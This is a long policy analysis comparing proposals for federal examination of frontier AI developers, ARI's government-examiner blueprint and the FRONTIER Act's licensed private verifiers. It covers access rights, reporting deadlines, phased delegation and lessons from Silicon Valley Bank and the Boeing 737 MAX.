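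In late 2021, more than a year before the run, examiners found serious weaknesses in the bank's planning for a sudden loss of cash. They downgraded its management in the summer of 2022 and began drafting an agreement requiring it to repair its risk management. They had still not delivered the agreement when the bank failed seven months later. Barr's review concluded that supervisors had underestimated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the weaknesses they did find. Staff kept collecting evidence and seeking consensus, and a policy shift in the preceding years had encouraged a less assertive approach.

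Silicon Valley Bank was not one of the giant banks whose supervision ARI wants to copy. It had grown very quickly, and the Fed had moved it into a more closely supervised group only in 2021. The case is therefore better evidence about the Fed's tools and habits than about its most intensive supervision teams, although those teams rely on the same kinds of findings and steps toward enforcement.

A seven-month delay would probably matter more in AI. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and by the end of June it had released Fable and OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6. An agreement that took seven months to draft could easily cover a model that the company had already replaced.

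ARI's rule on disputed safeguards would help, because it makes the developer halt until the parties settle the dispute, so the developer loses by delaying. But ARI sets no deadline for ordinary findings, such as Alder's missing logs. Congress could add one. For instance, any finding still open after 60 days could go to a named official, who would have to act on it or explain in writing why not.

The Fed also has protections that ARI's plan does not mention. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and it funds its own operations without annual appropriations from Congress. ARI would let Congress decide where to house the AI examiners, and suggests either a single entity with the hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory or several agencies led by the Commerce Department. A Commerce office that used the Fed's methods would still depend on Congress for its budget each year and report to a cabinet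 secretary.

### What federal examination exists now

Federal model testing began under President Biden, whose administration created the U.S. AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to help the government evaluate frontier models (Fortune, 2026). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the center test their models before release, and many of the other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

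Some results are public. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. More recently CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. The agreements with developers are voluntary and give CAISI models to test, but no power to demand a company's records or question its staff.

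CAISI is also small. A fact sheet on the June draft puts CAISI's appropriation at $15 million (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). If each specialist costs $350,000 a year with benefits and overhead, that pays for about 43 people and leaves nothing for the computing that tests require.

The center's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its plan to make a former Anthropic researcher the director and chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. The department gave no detailed reason, but The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) notes that Anthropic was then in conflict with the administration over military use of its models. Fall resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation (Collins, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just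 resigned*, 2026).

Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, gave most of the new testing work to other agencies. As Horizon describes it, the process has roughly three steps:

1. The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
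3. The developer of such a model may share it with the government before release.

The review window is 30 days, and the order provides no dedicated funding, according to Legis1 (2026), which summarizes a Congressional Research Service report on it. CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role. OpenAI and others in the industry objected, arguing that evaluation belongs in a civilian agency, not an intelligence service. The NSA has deep technical talent, but the Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

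This program examines much less than ARI would. The benchmark covers only one of ARI's five risk domains, cyber capability, and a developer can decline to take part. The order also does not provide for inspections of how a company runs its own safety tests.

### Whether the administration "regularly" prevents releases

ARI claims that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. Two well-documented cases from the two months before ARI published its blueprint partly support this claim.

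The first is the June 12 export control directive. The Commerce Department aimed it at foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but the public lost access altogether, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), presumably because Anthropic could not check every customer's citizenship. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The decision was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold.

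Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners. It said the government had asked for the limit, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, so the delay lasted about twelve days.

ARI's point about the unspecified criteria is well supported. The administration finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the public could not even tell which models it covers.

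"Regularly preventing" overstates what these two cases establish. In one, the government withdrew models that had already been released, and in the other it delayed a broad release by less than two weeks. Still, a developer that has seen a competitor lose its product may agree to government requests that never become public. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as involuntary preapproval in practice, and the Center for American Progress, usually on the opposite political side, reaches much the same view.

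The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system that no statute authorizes. The administration avoided that problem in June by using export control law, which Congress wrote for other purposes. Its officials have been fairly open about the goal. In May the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told an interviewer that models should be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe", like a drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration.

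### Other designs for a federal examiner

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a compulsory testing program in the Energy Department. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

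The Energy Department could sensibly do some of this work. Its three nuclear weapons laboratories have classified facilities and experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, Horizon notes, and private firms would struggle to match either. But testing a model before release comes too late for dangers that appear while only the developer's staff are using it. A testing program would also need inspectors to catch problems like Alder's copied figures.

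The House Science Committee took a more modest approach on June 25, when it advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text before the House Science Committee (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce three months to appoint a qualified director, whose duties would include evaluating and improving security measures. A statute would make the center harder to close or sideline, though a political appointee would still choose the director.

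The June discussion draft would have gone further and made CAISI a regulator. It authorized $100 million a year for the center, nearly seven times the current appropriation, and let it pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows.

By July the sponsors had removed nearly all of that. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. Instead, the office of the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would make rules and license private firms, and those firms would do the routine examinations.

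The bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions, under which the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. Unlike the department's other under secretaries, this one would not need Senate confirmation. The bill authorizes no appropriation or special pay, and it gives the office only a narrow power to charge fees. The new Under Secretary would still be looking for staff while the 180-day deadline for most of the regulations was running. Because the bill depends heavily on good licensing decisions, it should include more detail on who will make them and how that work will be funded.

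Trahan's November revision responds to some of this criticism by proposing an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary confirmed by the Senate. Confirmation would let senators reject an unqualified nominee and give the office a firmer legal basis. The office would still need examiners, so its appropriation and the hiring rules in the forthcoming bill text will matter more than the assistant secretary's title.

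### Could the government examine every developer itself?

So few companies build frontier models that the government might examine all of them itself, without private verifiers. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead among American developers, and names Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as others building frontier models.

A rough estimate suggests the cost is manageable. Suppose each developer needs four testers for each of ARI's five risk domains, plus a standing team of twelve inspectors. Suppose also that the office needs 40 people for standards, legal work and management, and that each employee costs $350,000 a year.

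| | Five developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 100 | 200 |
| Inspectors | 60 | 120 |
| Standards, legal and management staff | 40 | 40 |
| Total staff | 200 | 360 |
| Yearly cost of staff | $70 million | $126 million |

The $100 million a year in the June draft would cover the staff to examine five developers and leave $30 million for computing. A fee on the developers could pay for the whole office. A company has to spend at least $10 billion over three years to count as very large under the FRONTIER Act, so five such companies together spend at least $16.7 billion a year, and $100 million is about 0.6 percent of that. The same budget would not be enough for ten developers, although the cost would probably not double, because one team of biologists can test several companies' models.

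Government-only examination would have advantages. The examiners would not depend on developers for business, could use classified knowledge about weapons, and could apply one interpretation of the standards to everyone. ARI accepts most of this, but expects that as developers, products and risk domains multiply, the government will still have the expertise and too few examiners to keep up.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that competence is the tighter limit. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year, and leading developers pay experienced researchers several times that. Special pay authority would narrow the gap but not close it. The people who know most about testing frontier models tend to work at the companies that build them, which made the search for a CAISI director awkward. ARI would restrict movement between examiners and developers. This would guard against favoritism,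 but specialists would have to forgo the best-paid jobs in the field for some time after leaving government.

Private verifiers would only partly relieve this shortage. They could pay more, but they would recruit from the same small group of people, and every good tester they hired would be unavailable to the government.

The other serious objection is political. The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point built with good intentions becomes "a tool of political power" for whoever inherits it. Recent events give grounds for this worry. The Defense Department has been fighting in court to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and during the same months the Commerce Department restricted the company's models on criteria it never published. The restriction may have been justified, but outsiders cannot tell without public test results. An administration could also tell its examiners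 to go easy on a company it liked, and outsiders would not know unless someone else had also examined the company.

A private verifier's report could be compared with the government's findings, which is a good reason to have a second examiner even when there are only five developers. This protection would be limited, because under both ARI's plan and the FRONTIER Act the government approves verifiers and can revoke that approval. Published criteria, written reasons and a director whom the president could not dismiss at will would protect examiners more directly. ARI would write the criteria into the statute, but it does not say who would lead the examiners or who could fire them.

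## What accredited verifiers do: licensing, access and reports

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, private firms would do nearly all the routine examination that ARI assigns to federal employees. The bill specifies how a firm would get a license, what it could see and when it would report.

### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed the basic arrangement in 2019 under the name "regulatory markets". Clark was then policy director at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. In their scheme, a government sets a target outcome, such as a ceiling on accidents per million miles for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators and requires each car company to buy regulation from one of them. The private regulators compete on price and method, and a regulator loses its license if its clients have too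 many accidents.

Fathom, where Hadfield helped develop the idea further, narrowed the private party's job from regulating to verifying. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets safety standards, licensed organizations verify whether AI systems meet them, and the company that builds a system does neither. Companies that opt in would get a trusted label and more legal certainty. Philanthropy funds Fathom, which takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

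The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the very large developers, and the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no legal protection for them in exchange. One of OpenAI's top executives nevertheless endorsed a requirement for third-party safety reviews in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company may prefer an examiner it hires itself, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the checks would be strict.

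Some states have moved in the same direction. Illinois already requires audits, and lawmakers in Virginia and Connecticut considered independent verification in 2026. In New York, Senator Gounardes introduced the State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) in May, and the State Assembly's identical bill, *A. 11636* (2026), went to committee on July 29. Neither bill is known to have had a floor vote.

New York's bill would have a verifier check compliance once a year. Because a developer's framework may contain vague promises, such as "thorough" expert testing, the bill would require the verifier to report where the framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can assess compliance. The verifier would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk contradicted the verifier's findings. Congress could easily copy all of this into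 a federal compliance check.

Until the end of 2028, a New York developer could hire any verifier with which it had no financial ties. A state office would have to write accreditation rules by July 1, 2028, and from January 1, 2029, only accredited verifiers would qualify. This schedule would give verifiers some practice before the state had to decide which ones to accredit.

The New York plan may become irrelevant if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning third-party auditing and verification of catastrophic risk. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) praised the bill in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Trahan's office, but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

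### Getting a license

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would then file a plan covering:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use to judge a developer's framework and practices
- how it will prescribe fixes and check that the developer has made them
- how it will keep its methods up to date as models change
- any subcontractors it will use
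- the technical qualifications of everyone doing the work

Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses pass the bill's safety test. That test requires anticipated benefits to outweigh catastrophic risk.

No applicant could meet the requirement to ensure safety if it were read literally, because a verifier can only recommend changes. An official who wanted the system to work would probably ask instead whether the models would pass if the developer followed the verifier's recommendations. The regulations should adopt that reading explicitly, since the literal one would let an unfriendly official refuse every applicant. The rules must also provide for panels of experts on particular risks to advise on granting and revoking licenses.

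The FRONTIER Act offers one general license, whereas ARI would accredit verifiers one risk domain at a time. Under ARI's proposal, a security firm with excellent hackers but no biologists could seek accreditation for cyber capability alone, and a developer might need several specialists to cover all five domains. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same firm could subcontract the biology to a laboratory, name it in the plan, and remain fully responsible for its work. One verifier would then see the whole company, which helps with questions that cut across domains, such as who can overrule the safety officer. But the firm would be signing off on biology work that it may not be able to judge.

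The duty to hire a verifier would not begin until a suitable one existed. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by August 28. Suppose the Under Secretary granted the first license on February 1, 2028, to a verifier with room for a client. The existing very large developers would then have until February 1, 2029, to hire one. The first report could arrive as late as August 2029, 29 months after enactment.

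Licensing one verifier would start the countdown to the duty for every very large developer, even if that verifier could handle only one of them. If no applicant ever qualified, the duty would never begin, and no one would be responsible for regularly judging adequacy. New York's bill has the opposite weakness, because it would bar unaccredited verifiers from 2029 even if the state had accredited none. ARI avoids both problems by having government examiners work from the first day, at public expense.

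### Losing a license

The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a license after finding any of the following:

- The verifier's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models that it verified fail the bill's safety test.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
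- The verifier has failed to carry out its other duties under the bill.

A verifier can defend its license when a model it verifies fails the Under Secretary's test. Suppose the verifier reports in March that Alder, the hypothetical company, has a weak filter against biological weapons requests, and recommends a better one. Alder does nothing, and in June the Under Secretary finds that the model fails the test. The verifier keeps its license if it can show that the better filter would have been enough and that the model failed because Alder didn't act. If the verifier had recommended an improvement too small for the model to pass, it would lose its license, even though Alder would have ignored that too.

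This defense rewards a verifier for finding problems early and demanding real fixes, but also for listing every weakness it can think of, because a listed item may later save its license. Officials could then receive very long reports in which an urgent problem is hard to find. The regulations could reduce this risk by requiring verifiers to rank their findings by severity.

The rule on obsolete methods is harsh but probably necessary. A verifier whose plan relied on quick tests of biological knowledge, like those that Anthropic's models outgrew, would need to replace them. The bill requires verifiers to plan for keeping their methods current but doesn't specify whether they need permission to change an approved test. If they do, they will lose some of the speed that their supporters value most.

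Mandatory revocation would also cause problems in a small market. If the only two licensed verifiers served five developers and one lost its license, the other might not be able to take on all its work. An official who foresaw this would have a reason to avoid making the finding that triggers revocation. Congress would get some warning, because the bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of verifiers and whether they can meet demand.

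### What a verifier could see

A very large developer would have to give its verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. This is far more than CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, gets under its voluntary agreements. The verifier's access would cover models that only the developer's own staff use, as well as public ones.

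The developer could impose only reasonable security rules that are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Alder could probably require the verifier to examine its model on Alder's own computers, since a stolen copy would be worth billions. It would find it harder to justify requiring someone from its legal department to sit in on every interview.

Instructions for making a pathogen, which a verifier might extract from a model during testing, are dangerous even if they are not a trade secret. Read strictly, however, the bill would not let Alder impose a security rule to protect them. The Under Secretary's regulations on sensitive information could fill this gap, but filling it in the statute would be safer.

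Disputes will mostly be about what is "reasonably necessary". Suppose the verifier asks for a version of the model with its refusals removed, to learn what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, and Alder replies that the ordinary version is enough. The verifier could refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could seek a penalty or an injunction, but a lawsuit would take far longer than the assessment. In practice, the verifier's best leverage would be its report, which must describe any material limit on access. A blunt statement that Alder withheld the version most relevant to biological weapons would embarrass Alder and be useful to the Under Secretary.

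### One assessment, day by day

The verifier would have to report at least once every six months and could choose to report more often. Each report would describe the methods, the evidence, the weaknesses and the recommended fixes. The verifier's lead partner would sign it, certifying among other things that it omits nothing material and that the verifier has no conflict of interest.

Suppose the verifier concludes that Alder's biological limit, which allows 1 successful extraction of dangerous instructions in 200 attempts, is too loose. It recommends a limit of 1 in 2,000 and human review of suspicious conversations.

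| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 0 | The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and Alder at the same time. |
| March 15 | 14 | Alder's deadline to tell the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do. Alder accepts the human review but offers a limit of only 1 in 500. |
| March 22 | 21 | The verifier's deadline to give Alder a signed opinion on whether these steps are enough. It concludes that they are not. |
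| March 31 | 30 | Alder's deadline to send the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the opinion. Alder must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the March 1 report by this date. |

Because Alder and the government receive the report at the same time, Alder can't withhold it or be the first to explain it to the government. Alder could still see a draft in February and argue over the wording, though the regulations could limit this.

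Two weeks is enough time to change a written limit but not to retrain a model, so the verifier's opinion will often be about what Alder intends to do. The Under Secretary could later order an extra assessment to find out whether Alder did it. Officials could use the same power to have a verifier's findings reproduced, or to order a new assessment after an incident or a major change to a model.

By March 31, the Under Secretary knows that the verifier has rejected Alder's remedy. The bill does not automatically require Alder to change it, because regulations must still define when corrective action becomes mandatory. Until those regulations exist, the verifier's judgment is closer to formal advice than to a ruling.

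The public would know less, because Alder must publish the original report but not the later opinion. An outsider could learn that the verifier found the limit too loose, but not that it also found the remedy inadequate. State attorneys general who had opted in to the system would receive the assessment reports. Any of them could also challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it.

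### When the facts change between reports

A favorable report can go out of date long before the next one. The bill therefore requires a supplemental report when new information undermines an earlier finding of acceptable safety, shows that the recommended fixes are inadequate, or shows that a developer's earlier statements were wrong.

Suppose the March report found Alder's defenses against cyber misuse adequate. In May, outside researchers publish a new way around them. The verifier reruns its tests and decides on May 14 that its finding no longer holds. It then has seven days to report to Alder and the Under Secretary. If it takes all seven, Alder must answer the verifier by May 28, the verifier must give its opinion by June 4 at the latest, and Alder must send its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary by June 11.

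If the verifier also determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary would have the power to issue emergency orders. In this case, the referral would be due by May 17 and the supplemental report by May 21.

These deadlines run from the verifier's own decision. A verifier that spent three weeks checking whether the new attack worked would not be late, even though the danger existed all along. Some checking is sensible, because a false alarm could take a useful product off the market. But a verifier reluctant to upset a client could use that freedom to delay. Requiring verifiers to tell the Under Secretary within a day or two of starting a serious inquiry would help, without forcing them to reach a conclusion too soon.

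The bill's publication duty doesn't cover supplemental reports. Alder's website could therefore keep displaying the favorable March report until the next regular one, up to six months later, while the government held a document withdrawing that report's main finding. There may be good reasons not to publicize a new attack before Alder has fixed the problem, but after that there is little reason to leave readers with a conclusion the verifier has withdrawn.

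### The compliance audit

The third party that audits a large developer's compliance each year would need demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in frontier model safety, but not a license. It could have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer could not make payment depend on the results.

The auditor would report whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework, and describe and explain any material deviations. The auditor would also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the executives responsible for the framework have real authority. This audit would probably catch Alder's copied test figures.

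Unlike a licensed verifier, the auditor doesn't have to send anything to the government under the bill. Alder receives the report and has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to federal and state officials. The auditor also has no express duty to refer an imminent danger, and Alder may impose confidentiality rules and forbid note-taking or copying. An auditor who discovered the fabricated test in the first week might have no clear way to warn the Under Secretary.

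The bill is inconsistent about what the Under Secretary would see. One provision gives the Under Secretary a redacted audit report, even when the Under Secretary requests the report. Another requires any developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full version. The full version is more useful, and one sentence in the bill could fix this.

The adequacy process also covers compliance. A very large developer's post-assessment report must summarize its verifier's finding on whether the company followed its framework, but the list of required contents for the verifier's own report doesn't include that finding. Alder would therefore get opinions on compliance from two firms, and the bill has no procedure for resolving any disagreement between them. AVERI has asked the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions, and this one seems a good candidate.

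For the other large developers, the audit would be the only regular outside check. A developer that relied on the fifty-question virology quiz could pass the audit every year, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements ruled the quiz out.

### Who should judge adequacy

The FRONTIER Act licenses only the firms that judge adequacy, and lets auditors check compliance without official approval. ARI would have only the government judge adequacy, and would let verifiers check compliance only if they are accredited and supervised.

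| Decision | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| What must every framework contain? | The Under Secretary, by regulation | The regulator, on a fixed cycle |
| Who may examine developers? | The Under Secretary licenses adequacy verifiers; developers choose their own compliance auditors | The government examines, and accredits any verifiers by risk domain |
| Does the developer follow its framework? | An unlicensed auditor | Government examiners, with accredited verifiers later |
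| Is the framework good enough? | A licensed verifier, for very large developers only | Government examiners |
| What happens to a developer that falls short? | Federal officials, opted-in state attorneys general and the courts | The government, with court review of emergency orders |

Neither plan fully follows Fathom's principle that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be three separate bodies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the tester would set much of the standard through its choice of methods. Under ARI's plan, the government would both write the standard and test against it, at least for adequacy.

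ARI's best argument is that the government would learn from doing the assessments itself. An examiner who finds that a quiz misses real danger also learns what the next standards should require. If private firms did that work, officials would get the knowledge secondhand and gradually become less able to tell a good assessment from a bad one, even though they would still have to decide which verifiers should get a license and which should lose it.

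Supporters of the bill expect verifiers to adapt faster than officials could. In the endorsements collected by the Office of Rep. Trahan, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation predicts that they will let oversight "evolve as fast as the technology". This argument is plausible for testing methods but weaker for disputes about how much danger the public should accept. A verifier may well know better than an official how often a filter fails, but that knowledge gives it no special claim to decide whether 1 failure in 500 is tolerable.

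Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment favors federal third-party evaluation partly because it would build capacity outside the "exec branch scrambles" over new models. This reason seems stronger after the events of 2026. A verifier's written judgment would go to state attorneys general and be partly public, so outsiders could compare it with decisions like the June restriction of Anthropic's models. ARI's plan would provide an outside opinion on compliance in its later phases, but no formal outside opinion on adequacy, where political pressure is likely to do the most harm.

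Congress could get most of both benefits by treating the verifier's opinion as evidence and leaving the decision to the government. The Under Secretary might have 30 days after receiving the opinion to accept or reject it in writing, with reasons. In the example above, an official would have to decide whether Alder's limit of 1 in 500 was good enough, and the verifier's objection would remain on the record. This seems compatible with ARI's rule against delegating judgments of adequacy, since ARI already wants verifiers to contribute assessments to the next round of standards. But the government would need staff who understand the dispute, though far fewer than if it did every assessment itself.

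Trahan's revision of the bill is expected to guarantee verifiers access, have the government assign them to developers, and require them to recommend corrections. Targeted News Service carried her announcement before the full bill text was available, so the details may change. The July text already gives verifiers a broad right of access, and a quick way to settle disputes would improve it more than stronger wording would. It also requires reports to include recommended fixes, so a new duty would add little unless developers had to adopt the fixes or justify refusing them. Government assignment would be the biggest change, because the July text lets Alder choose the firm that decides whether its safety framework is good enough.

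## Moving examination work to verifiers without losing federal capacity

ARI would also let the government assign verifiers to developers, but only in the last of three phases. Federal examiners would first check compliance alone and then alongside private firms. The government would keep judging adequacy itself in all three phases.

### The three phases

Each risk domain would move through the phases separately, so cyber examinations could reach phase three while harmful manipulation examinations were still in phase one.

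- **Phase one:** Federal examiners do every examination.
- **Phase two:** Federal examiners and one accredited verifier each examine the developer. The developer chooses the verifier.
- **Phase three:** Two accredited verifiers examine the developer. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

A domain would leave phase one only after an official named in the statute, such as the Secretary of Commerce, certified that enough accredited verifiers could do the work. ARI wants the official to apply "fixed criteria" but does not propose any. It also wants the government to keep doing a share of the examinations in every domain, cycle and phase, but does not specify the size of that share. A Secretary who wanted a smaller federal office could certify a domain once two small firms were accredited, and keep 1 percent of the examinations, without breaking any rule ARI has written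 down.

ARI also does not explain how a domain would move back if verifiers closed or lost their accreditation. Federal examiners would presumably take over again, but they could do so only if the government had kept enough of them.

### How many examinations each phase needs

Suppose every developer needs one examination in each risk domain per cycle, and the permanent federal share is 10 percent of all examinations.

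| Phase | Examiner | Five developers, five domains | Ten developers, seven domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Government | 25 | 70 |
| Two | Government | 25 | 70 |
| Two | Verifiers | 25 | 70 |
| Three | Verifiers | 50 | 140 |
| Three | Government | 6 | 16 |

The government would need to conduct at least six of the 56 phase three examinations to reach 10 percent of the total, and six would give it just under 11 percent. If it had to reach 10 percent in each domain separately, it would need two examinations per domain, because one in eleven is only 9 percent. The total would then be 10 examinations in the smaller case and, by the same reasoning, 21 in the larger.

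Phase two would add to the government's work. ARI expects to need verifiers because of the volume of examinations, but in this phase federal examiners would do as many examinations as before while also accrediting and inspecting the verifiers. In return, the government could compare its findings with each verifier's and learn how good the verifier was before depending on it. In the smaller case, it would get 25 pairs of findings per cycle, each pair covering the same developer and domain. ARI does not set a minimum length for this phase, but two full cycles would seem sensible because a verifier can do well once by luck.

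The relief comes in phase three, which also creates a large demand for private staff. The earlier estimate of federal staffing assumed four testers per examination. At that rate, 50 examinations would take up to 200 private testers, and 140 would take up to 560. The real numbers would be lower because one team can examine several developers.

There may not be enough examinations to justify moving them to verifiers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security + Technology as a critique of OpenAI's federal proposal, Khan (2026) points to the private assessors that check cloud services for the federal government, an arrangement that makes sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle. Khan finds that reason weak when there are roughly five frontier developers, though a mixed system would be reasonable if model versions and internal deployments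 multiplied. They may well multiply. If five developers each released four major models a year, and every release needed examining in all five domains, federal examiners would face 100 examinations a year in phase one instead of 25.

### Would the government still do the primary work?

In its table of responsibilities, ARI assigns the government "the primary assurance function" without limiting this to any phase. But in phase three the government would do about 11 percent of the compliance examinations, and ARI says that in a mature market verifiers "principally" drive these examinations.

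Adequacy work raises the federal figure. If each of the 25 judgments of adequacy counts as an examination, the government would do 31 of 81, or 38 percent. It would still do less than half the work, so the table is accurate for phase three only if "primary" refers to authority. The government would have plenty of that. ARI reserves these tasks for it permanently:

- auditing compliance examinations
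- settling disagreements between examiners
- developing standards for new and contested capabilities
- continuously inspecting verifiers' work
- carrying out for-cause examinations
- judging adequacy in every domain

Most of these tasks require people who could have done the original examination. The permanent share would keep federal examiners in practice, but at 10 percent it would cover only one or two developers in each domain per cycle.

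The government's share of examinations also affects how many bad examinations it catches. Disagreement between two verifiers is a warning, but there is no such warning when both miss the same fault. Suppose both verifiers miss a fault in 2 of the 25 combinations of developer and domain, and that a federal examiner would always find it. If the government examines six combinations at random, it has a 43 percent chance of finding at least one of these faults in that cycle. If it does 25 percent of all examinations, it examines 17 combinations and has a 91 percent chance. But it examined only 25 in phase one, so most of the savings would be gone.

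Congress should probably write into the statute at least a minimum share of examination work that federal examiners must keep. Without that minimum, an agency under budget pressure will find it easy to cut their share.

### When two examinations disagree

Under ARI's plan, any significant difference between two examinations would prompt a review and could lead to a for-cause examination. A verifier's accreditation could be at risk if the regulator found bad faith.

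Bad faith will often be hard to establish. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, has promised that testers can extract dangerous biological instructions in no more than 1 of every 200 attempts. The verifier Alder chose and the verifier the government assigned each make 600 attempts. Alder's verifier succeeds twice, which is within the limit, and the government's succeeds nine times, which is not. If both were measuring the same failure rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in about 1 of every 15 such comparisons.

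A reviewer would first check that both firms tested the same version of the model, and then have each firm run the other's attack methods. If the second firm's methods worked better no matter which firm ran them, the first firm was less skilled but not dishonest. ARI mentions consequences for accreditation only after a finding of bad faith, so an honest but weak verifier could stay accredited through many such reviews unless routine inspections caught it. The law should also allow repeated poor work to affect a verifier's accreditation.

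It should also settle what happens to Alder's model in the meantime. ARI would halt development or deployment when people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, but the two verifiers disagree about whether Alder kept its own promise. Unless the halt also covers that kind of dispute, Alder could release the model based on the more favorable report.

Verifiers would have a reason to reach similar answers because disagreement attracts scrutiny. Requiring both to file before either saw the other's results would help. In phase two, the government would be both one of the examiners and the judge of any disagreement, so a separate federal team could decide those cases. Examinations that settle disputes should not count toward the permanent share, or a few bad disputes could use up all six and leave the government no chance to find faults that both verifiers had missed.

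### What the FAA lost by delegating to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw Boeing's program, which had roughly 1,500 company employees. By November 2016, as the 737 MAX neared approval, the FAA had delegated 79 of the airplane's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

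The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA staff did not know about the change. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two MAX flights that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

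The FAA had kept the legal authority to take back any of this work. It lacked the knowledge to see that it should.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who does delegated work. It may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The act also authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep specialists such as engineers and software experts.

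In 2019, the FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it returned part of that work to Boeing, and the two began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This arrangement resembles ARI's permanent share, except that the FAA kept about half of the work.

Boeing handled 87 percent of the MAX plans, and verifiers would do 89 percent of the compliance examinations in ARI's phase three if the federal share were 10 percent. The arrangements differ in that verifiers would work for firms separate from the developers, and ARI would have the government itself judge whether each framework is adequate. But a small federal staff would again learn most of what it knew about developers' conduct from other people's reports.

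ARI's plan would leave the development of standards for new kinds of capability to the government but let verifiers examine anything within a certified domain. That might include a new kind of attack within the cyber domain, much as MCAS was a new feature on a familiar airplane. Congress could draw on the 2020 act and add a requirement that federal examiners test any such capability themselves at least once before verifiers take over.

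### How often inspectors find weak audits

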